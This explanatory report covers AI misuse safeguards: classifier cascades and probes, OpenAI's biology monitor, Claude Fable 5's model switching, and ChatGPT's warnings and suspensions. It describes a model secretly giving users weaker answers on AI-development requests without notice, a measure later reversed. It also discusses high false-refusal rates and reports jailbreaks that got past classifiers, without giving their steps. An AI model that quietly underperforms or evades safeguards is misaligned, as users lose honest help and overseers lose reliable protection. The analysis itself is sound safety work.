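At the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe alone caught more attacks than the cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as many as the better one. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so students and researchers would have been affected most if it could block answers by itself.

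In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1. The final score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.65, which means an estimated probability of about 66% that the exchange is harmful. The classifier would have to score below about −2.4 to bring that probability under 50%. Whether the system blocks the answer depends on the final threshold Anthropic sets.

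The combination works well because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the better classifier's. This makes sense, because both classifiers judge the text from outside the model, while the probe uses the model's activations. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks on which they measured the results, so the results slightly overstate how well the combination works. Equal weights did nearly as well, though, so the benefit doesn't depend on careful tuning of the weights.

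### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems: a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and the three newer ones. Compute use is relative to the 2025 design and includes only the checks.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
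| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving, since Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that the final system is more secure is encouraging but weaker than the precise figures suggest. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were no harder to break than the 2025 design, and vulnerabilities turned up independently, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts,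 compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. Under the same assumptions, a difference at least this favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

In the contests for the last two systems, the organisers also replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. These changes probably made participants more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

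The refusal rate for the final system comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system checked real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the final score flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. If the system had refused every exchange the probe escalated, users would have lost over 100 times as many answers.

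Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that are flagged, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Most of the flags may still be wrong. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a million exchanges would contain ten such attempts and produce 500 flags, at least 490 of them false.

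### Why the older system has two refusal rates

The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the 2025 design, but Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38%. The two figures measure different things on different versions of the system. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals among 5,000 sampled conversations, using the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers and their thresholds. For the table, Cunningham and colleagues built their own version with rules on all four kinds of weapon. They set its thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, then measured refusals during its first week on real traffic.

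Anthropic calculated its 87% drop in refusals by comparing the final system's rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. The table gives a fairer comparison because the researchers tuned its systems in similar ways. It shows a drop from 0.073% to 0.05%, or about 32%. The final system refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier and the cascade did.

The choice of rules affects refusals at least as much as the design does. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved 2025 method to the prototype's broader weapons rules, it refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the increase they measured for the rules on chemical weapons alone.

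### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI's biology monitor also has two stages, but the first, a fast classifier, flags material by topic rather than by danger and passes it to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the checks cover the user's messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

A homework question about cell division should get a low score from Anthropic's probe and get no further checks. OpenAI's topic classifier would send the same question to the reasoning model, which makes the system expensive for a service with many biology students. The advantage of checking the topic is that a question's subject is usually easier to recognise than its purpose.

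| Check | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier: is this about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model: is this dangerous help? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If both recall figures applied to the same traffic and the errors were independent, the system would catch about 80% of dangerous exchanges (0.960 × 0.838). It should do better in practice, because OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. On those cases, about 35% of what the model flagged was permitted content. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible.

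When people reach GPT-5 through another developer's application, the company may hold back the whole answer for a user it has already flagged until the monitor finishes its check. In other cases, it may run the check while the model writes and interrupt the answer if necessary. This is sensible because most users keep their streamed answers and only flagged users have to wait.

OpenAI also paid for attacks on its own system. Over ten days, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a biological weapon, and the company says its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which had access to details of the safeguards that ordinary attackers lack, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was fixing the weakness when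 it published the card, and said that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many flags and eventually lost their account.

In July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. When these classifiers detect that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the answer. The pause keeps unchecked text off the screen, and FreoStream's slow second check would need one for the same reason. A user whose answer is wrongly flagged may notice only a short delay.

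Published jailbreak results don't always include these outside checks. The main jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure the model without its production classifiers, so they can't show how hard the complete system is to break.

### What slips past the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier could act as jailbreaks, even if the classifier itself worked correctly. The leak of 128 tokens from the 2025 prototype is an example. The researchers recommend testing the whole system from end to end.

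Some traffic may bypass the classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors' chats went without these filters for 11 months. The 133 million exchanges were about 80 times the total number of attempts in the contests on the four systems, though contractors are presumably much less likely to ask for a weapon than people paid to try.

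Companies can also retrain their classifiers to block a new jailbreak, but only after they learn that it exists. After someone bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

Anthropic now has another way to find misuse that its classifiers miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude reviews each conversation immediately after answering. Prompted by a short instruction, Claude reports whether the user's request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm was involved and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more tokens.

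On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, far too many for blocking answers. This error rate is more acceptable when self-assessment is used to rank conversations for human review. Zhang and colleagues report that, used this way since June 2026, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

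## Claude Fable 5: switching to a weaker model or pausing the chat

When a classifier covers whole fields such as biology, blocking every flagged request would leave many harmless users without an answer. With Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, a different model answers most flagged requests instead.

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 is for a small group of vetted organisations and runs without some of those classifiers. In April, the company had withheld an earlier model of this class from the public because it was so good at hacking.

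Anthropic's launch announcement lists the subjects that triggered a switch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered these requests, and the user saw a notice.

Switching to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. It also makes a false flag less annoying for the user. If users find losing an answer ten times as annoying as getting a weaker one, an operator that switches models can make ten times as many false flags as one that withholds answers and cause the same total annoyance.

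Switching models can also backfire, because the weaker model may be less careful. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that a later version, Fable 5.1, behaved slightly worse in alignment tests with its fallback models than without them. The fallback models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

### What the user sees and can do

In Anthropic's apps, the switch works as it does for Claude Opus 5, and the weaker model stays selected unless the user switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the weaker model has its own safeguards and may also block the request. If it does, the user can edit the message and retry.

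Automatic switching is on by default. If the user turns it off, a flag pauses the chat until the user edits the message or sends it to a less capable model.

The better setting depends on the work. Suppose a programmer leaves Fable rewriting a large program overnight, and a classifier flags something at 1 a.m. If switching is off, work stops until the programmer returns at 8 a.m., but if it is on, a weaker model may spend those seven hours changing the program. Pausing seems safer when mistakes would be hard to find and undo, while switching is more convenient for separate questions whose answers the user reads right away.

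Anthropic now blocks some requests without offering another model, including attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. At launch, distillation attempts (collecting a model's outputs to train another model) went to Opus 4.8. Sending a request for hidden reasoning to another model would presumably let the sender collect that model's reasoning instead.

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface don't get automatic switching by default. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the service blocks the request and returns the refusal category. Developers can write their own retry or opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers. The response then records the switch, but users will know about it only if the developer's application shows it.

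Users of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to do more of this themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* said that users whose message was blocked could continue the conversation with the older Sonnet 4, rephrase the message or send feedback. It also warned that the filters could react to git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program, because they look like coded text. Developers had to write their own retry code, as Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* explains.

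### Who pays for a blocked request

If a classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, Anthropic charges nothing when the flag concerns cybersecurity, but charges for the input when it concerns biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already produced.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current version at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost of a block in a 50,000-token conversation, without the discount for text the model has already processed.

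| When the block comes | Cybersecurity flag | Biology flag |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | $0 | $0.40 |
| After 500 tokens of output | $0.42 | $0.42 |

If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that answer separately at Opus rates. Opus can't reuse Fable's saved work and has to process the earlier conversation again, so Anthropic gives a credit for the extra cost.

Anthropic says it charges for some blocks to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who sent a million test messages of 1,000 tokens each would pay $8,000 even if the classifier blocked every one, while a user with one blocked message of that length would pay less than a cent. The charge would be unlikely to stop a government, but it prevents attackers from testing the classifier for free.

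The company also says these categories have its lowest false-positive rates. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 counts a flag as a false positive only if the classifier "is not intended to block" that use. The biology classifier is meant to block many legitimate questions in toxicology and drug design, so a toxicologist can pay for a blocked request about harmless work without the block counting as a false positive.

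### Under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% the company reported for its newest Constitutional Classifiers, because the two measure different things.

The 0.05% is the share of exchanges flagged under rules that covered only four kinds of weapon, while the 5% is an upper limit on the share of sessions with at least one flag under much broader rules. If a session has 20 exchanges and flags fall independently, flagging 0.05% of exchanges would affect about 1% of sessions. Fable 5's classifiers would then have affected at most about five times as many sessions, a difference the broader rules could easily explain.

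Like the 0.05%, the 5% includes correct flags. It is also an average, and the rate varies widely between users. If 4% of sessions were about biology and nearly all of them triggered a switch, a biology student would almost never get an answer from Fable 5, but the average could still be below 5%.

The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

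Security work had similar problems. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine tasks to Opus 4.8. These included basic forensics and incident response, which are mostly defensive. This was one person's initial testing, but Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates for routine cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic expected complaints but released the model anyway, later explaining that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A biologist whose questions all went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before the launch, when that was the company's best public model, and people in most other fields gained a better one. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but it gets weaker as other companies release stronger models that biologists could use instead.

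### False alarms outside biology and security

False flags can also reduce the quality of work unrelated to the restricted subjects. paddo compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The test has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs, and none in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

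Each model's score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap is only about 1.8 times its own standard error, and chance could explain part of it. Anthropic also says the safeguards in this test were an earlier, less precise version, so users of the released model should lose somewhat less than five points.

Some other tests probably exaggerate the loss. On two benchmarks of office and computer tasks, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. An app user with automatic switching would have received an answer from Opus, which might have been good enough.

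### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic initially treated requests for help developing advanced language models differently from requests on the other subjects. If someone asked for help designing the systems that train such models, for example, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well than it could, and the user would get no notice.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original system card on how Anthropic made the model's answers less useful. Anthropic could change the text the model received, add "steering vectors" (fixed sets of numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction), or use a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. It had already used the first method against spam and malware, but there the added instructions are meant to keep answers harmless.

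Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the terms alone would not stop companies willing to break them.

The company expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. If these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% or more of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the true share may have been much lower.

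### Why hide a safeguard?

Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard by changing a flagged request until they no longer see a notice. A visible classifier therefore has to be robust, which takes time. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said that hidden safeguards could be narrower, so it could release them quickly with very few false positives.

This is an advantage, and Guru, the workplace chatbot company, keeps its error messages vague after a suspected jailbreak for much the same reason. But Guru's users at least know something went wrong, while Fable 5's users would have thought they were getting the model's best work.

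The secrecy was also only partial, because Anthropic described the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page document. A rival laboratory with a team studying Claude would probably read that page and could check important answers against another model, but a small company whose request was wrongly flagged would be much less likely to know that it should check.

Ready, who runs a small travel app, worried about this. He had trained his own models to rank search results, and he argued that the line between such work and frontier research is unclear. If Claude gave him bad advice, he wouldn't be able to tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden limit had taken effect.

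For most users, the hidden limit would have been an unlikely explanation for a bad answer. If 5% of a model's answers are bad for ordinary reasons and hidden limits spoil another 0.03%, the limits cause only about one bad answer in 170. But in an organisation where the limits spoiled 30% of answers, they would cause about nine bad answers in ten. A user who doesn't know which group they belong to might spend days looking for a mistake in their own code.

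Hidden limits also make false positives harder to correct. After a visible switch, the user can rephrase the request, choose another model or report the error. Anthropic says it uses such reports to narrow its safeguards, but users can't report a limit they can't see. Outsiders would have had difficulty checking Anthropic's claim of very few false positives, and the company would have had less evidence of its mistakes.

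Hidden limits can also spoil research. Understanding AI reports that critics worried about academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. If Fable 5 deliberately performed badly on a test of how well it does AI research, a researcher could record the result as its true ability, and others might then rely on that result.

### The reversal

Anthropic walked back its covert limits on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests about developing advanced models would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like requests about cybersecurity and biology. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

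The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had asked for roughly this change. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, even if they were frustrating. He objected to a model becoming less intelligent without notice, and asked why there was no classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly. Anthropic answered that a robust visible classifier takes time. It promised one within a week of the launch, so the delay it had wanted to avoid was probably short, unless it accepted a worse classifier.

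The notice doesn't address objections to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. That objection applies just as much to a visible switch. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

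Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thinks it is legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using its models to build frontier systems, even if its motive is partly competitive, but he calls the original approach a serious mistake. The objection to secrecy is the stronger of the two, because people who know they have been refused can use a different tool, and that is true whether or not the restriction is justified.

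### Withdrawal and return

Two days after the reversal, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had imposed export controls on both models on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

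Anthropic argues that this was a minor failure. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to the models and the report could check the comparison.

Anthropic's explanation depends on its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. It had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The mildest jailbreaks only get answers to requests within the margin, so they defeat the classifier without producing anything very dangerous. More serious ones get the model to help with a particular harmful task, and universal jailbreaks are the worst kind. Anthropic places the Amazon method in the mildest group.

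Besides causing false positives, a wide margin therefore creates many more ways to break the rules harmlessly, and people outside the company may find it hard to tell a harmless breach from a dangerous one. Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how much capability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score low on added capability.

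The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier against the Amazon method. The classifier caused more false flags during ordinary coding and debugging. paddo recalls that users thought the model had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmark indicated that the model was the same and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

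The new classifier's benefit is less clear. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Someone repeating the Amazon experiment might therefore get much the same result, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The block would be more useful if a similar method could elicit abilities that only Fable 5 has.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

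Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. The August update to the biology classifier cut biology-related switches by about 85%. It was meant to let Fable 5 explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help doctors with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a switch, now to the newer Opus 5.

Anthropic gives the blood-pressure drug captopril as an example of why these fields are difficult. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. When a user asks for help with such work, a classifier can't easily distinguish someone who wants a medicine from someone who wants a poison.

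Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also mentions 85% fewer interventions on biology questions, but that figure probably refers to the August improvement, since Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to its system card. The changes also had a commercial purpose. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

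Fable 5.1 also lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. Writing exploits still triggers a switch to a weaker model. The company kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, so Fable 5.1's classifiers remained more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. It still shares its underlying model with a less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table shows what happens to flagged requests in Claude's apps when automatic switching is on.

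| Subject of the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as exploits and malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry with both harmful and beneficial uses | Opus 5 answers |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Anthropic blocks the request |

Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that offer looser safeguards and access to Mythos 5.2. For people whose harmless work looks the same as harmful work, verification is more promising than a better classifier because it uses information about the person that isn't in the message.

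People outside these programmes now face a bigger drop in quality when a cybersecurity classifier fires. In June, Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's next best model. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but it still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, likely because the newer models are too good at hacking to be safe substitutes. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

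## ChatGPT in late 2026: warnings, ended chats and suspended accounts

Switching to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, helps only if the weaker model can answer safely. No model should produce sexual material about children, so OpenAI restricts the accounts of users who request it.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI added a new response to these requests, which ChatGPT was already blocking. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the response's purpose as interrupting the behaviour and pointing people towards help.

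### A warning and a day without ChatGPT

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes what happens when a ChatGPT user tries to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The user sees a warning about the consequences, with information on where to get help. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to the closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

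OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how many violations lead to each step, or how long the longer restrictions last. Some cases will skip the early steps. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse images once they know about them, so a user can be reported the first time they upload one.

The pause may be milder than OpenAI's earlier practice. In 2025, the company banned accounts for such attempts, as it explained in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). If a pause now replaces some of those bans, a person flagged by mistake loses access for a day instead of losing the account, but someone who meant the request can try again.

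Users can appeal a temporary suspension through a link in the email that announces it, according to OpenAI's help page on account restrictions. The page gives no deadline for a decision. If a review takes more than a day, the suspension will end before the user hears back, although the appeal could still matter if the violation would otherwise count towards a heavier penalty later. Removing the conversation also makes an appeal harder, because the user can't reread the flagged message.

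OpenAI seems to have published no error rate for the warnings, but it released figures for a new image classifier that it announced on the same day and offers free to vetted organisations. Newsroom America reports that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, so the share of flagged images that were abusive would rise from 20% to about 38%.

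Reviewers at fal, an early partner that hosts AI models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another early partner, the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, though a correct flag may not lead to one. These figures are for images, so they don't measure how often written requests lead to wrongful suspensions.

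### The trial of warnings on Pornhub

OpenAI developed its warnings with advice from two child-protection groups, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and two academics. One of the academics, Joel Scanlan of the University of Tasmania, had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. The news reports don't name the trial, but it was probably reThink, which ran on the British version of Pornhub. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) could also be referring to a trial of ChatGPT's own messages, but no results from such a trial seem to be public.

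*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project worked. From February 2021, people in Britain who searched Pornhub for terms linked to child abuse saw a warning that the material was illegal. The warning referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. In March 2022, the project added a simple chatbot with prewritten replies, which appeared with the warning. Searches for any of more than 28,000 banned terms in several languages triggered both, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, the charity that operated the chatbot.

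The researchers compared periods with and without the chatbot, including four weeks in summer 2023 when the project switched it off. They had no control group of users without warnings.

| Period | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The share was about a fifth lower with the chatbot than a year earlier without it, and it was higher again when the chatbot was off. All three differences were statistically significant. This is consistent with the chatbot putting people off, but the months are a year apart, and other things could have changed in between. The project had also rewritten the warning twice in the weeks before it switched the chatbot off. After the chatbot returned, the share of searches did not differ significantly from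 that in the original warning-only period, though the researchers had only a few weeks of data.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether the warning itself works. The data began in July 2021, months after the warning first appeared, so there is no data from before the warning for comparison. Searches for abuse material fell over the following two years, and Scanlan told WIRED, "So the deterrence messages do work." But the trial is better evidence for adding a chatbot to a warning than for showing a warning at all, and OpenAI's new measure relies mainly on a warning.

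Behaviour after the warning is also hard to interpret. Of about 2.18 million browsing sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had only one. Scanlan and colleagues call these the "desist group" and suggest the warning may have led these users to stop. However, the group also includes anyone who typed an ambiguous term once and would never have repeated it. The team acknowledges that others may have stopped searching on Pornhub but continued elsewhere.

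About 0.15% of the warned sessions triggered the warning at least eight times. In these sessions, searches were no less likely to trigger a warning at the end than at the beginning.

Few people followed the referral to the helpline. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and prompted 1,656 requests for information about Stop It Now, or roughly one for every 1,700 appearances. People visited the helpline's website through the chatbot 490 times. Helpline staff identified 68 calls and chats, from 46 people, that the project had probably prompted. The true number could be higher, because callers didn't always mention what they had seen, or lower, because some of the 46 may have seen a warning on another site.

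The headline of WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos* goes well beyond these results, because many of the 4.4 million warnings went to the same people and the trial couldn't show how many people stopped searching. Still, reThink was unusually open. Scanlan says in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* that several large platforms had used such messages but that he had never seen a public evaluation of them.

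### From a search box to a chatbot

Scanlan and colleagues think similar warnings could be useful outside pornography sites if operators adapt them. ChatGPT differs from Pornhub in several ways that could make a warning more or less effective.

The first difference is that Pornhub compared a few words with a list that included ambiguous terms, while a chatbot's classifier can read the whole conversation. The classifier therefore has a better chance of distinguishing a request for abuse material from a parent's question about keeping a child safe. If fewer innocent people see the warning, a larger share of those who do will be people it might deter. Each warning could then have a larger effect, on average, than on Pornhub, even if the message were no more persuasive.

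ChatGPT's penalty is also much heavier, because users lose the conversation and a day's access. Pornhub users could close the warning and carry on, and many watched other videos on the site. Nobody in the trial received a suspension, so its results can't be used to predict the effect of one. A suspension could deter people more strongly by showing that the company has connected the request to their account. It could also lead them to use an AI model that runs on their own computer, where no company checks the messages.

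Repeated exposure weakened reThink's effect, most noticeably after the first three months. The researchers suspect that many later warnings went to people who had already seen one, and recommend changing the message from time to time. ChatGPT's message may lose its effect more slowly, because the first warning ends the session and a user can't see ten in one evening.

The share of users who make another attempt in the month after they regain access would be a better measure of success than the number of violations, because a suspended user can't commit another violation for 24 hours. OpenAI could randomly assign users to different warnings and compare these shares. With about 3,200 users in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%. Every group could receive a warning, but OpenAI still couldn't tell whether people had moved to another service.

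### Ending chats that fixate on violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also be able to end some chats about violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can automatically end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens in several chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

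People can fixate on violence without asking for anything the policy prohibits. OpenAI handles violations separately, by banning accounts it decides have broken its rules on violent activity. Ending a chat is therefore closer to a precaution than a punishment, although the user may not see it that way.

The plan also changes answers in chats that continue. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information the user could misuse. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs (Constantin, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, 2026). Teenagers face stricter limits on practical information about weapons, even when a question appears harmless, according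 to Reuters (*OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026).

Some of the system was already running. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It was still working on a similar alert for paused accounts. The new safeguards were due to start arriving within a few weeks of the announcement, but OpenAI gave no date for any particular one. By mid-November, its help page linked to a guide for people whose chats had ended or whose accounts it had suspended over violence, which suggests the feature was already live or about to be.

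OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or disclosed the threshold for ending a chat, how many ended chats lead to a pause, or how often the system is wrong. Users can appeal a suspension by email, but the help page doesn't mention a way to appeal a single ended chat. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026. Error rates would be the most useful addition, because a count of ended chats can't show whether the system ended the right ones.

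It is also unclear whether a separate classifier or ChatGPT's own model decides to end a chat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists several detection tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Wrongful endings would be easier to correct if a classifier were responsible.

False flags may also matter to people who use ChatGPT at work. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* explains how the owner of an eligible company workspace can have safety alerts sent to the company's own software. If the alerts cover chats like these, an employer could learn about a novelist's violent scene.

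### How much repeated flags prove

Both of OpenAI's systems get stricter as an account collects more flags. This is reasonable if false flags are independent, because then few people get two by accident. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users, who each get an average of 0.0001 false flags a year. About 10,000 people would be wrongly flagged at least once that year, but probably no more than one or two would be wrongly flagged twice.

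False flags are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A child-protection worker who asks about grooming every week is much more likely to be falsely flagged than someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes. If 10,000 such workers averaged 0.2 false flags a year each, about 1,800 of them would get at least one, and about 175 would get two or more. Nearly all the people wrongly treated as repeat offenders would then come from a small group with good reasons for their questions.

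An operator can reduce the problem by having a person read the earlier chats before imposing a longer restriction. It can also let old flags expire, since three flags in a week are much more worrying than three in five years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether its flags expire.

According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company may stop the distribution of a custom version of ChatGPT that contains problematic material, but its builder can remove the material or appeal. OpenAI bans builders only in a very limited set of cases. Ordinary users can't repair a conversation that has already ended, so an accurate record of past violations matters more to them than to builders.

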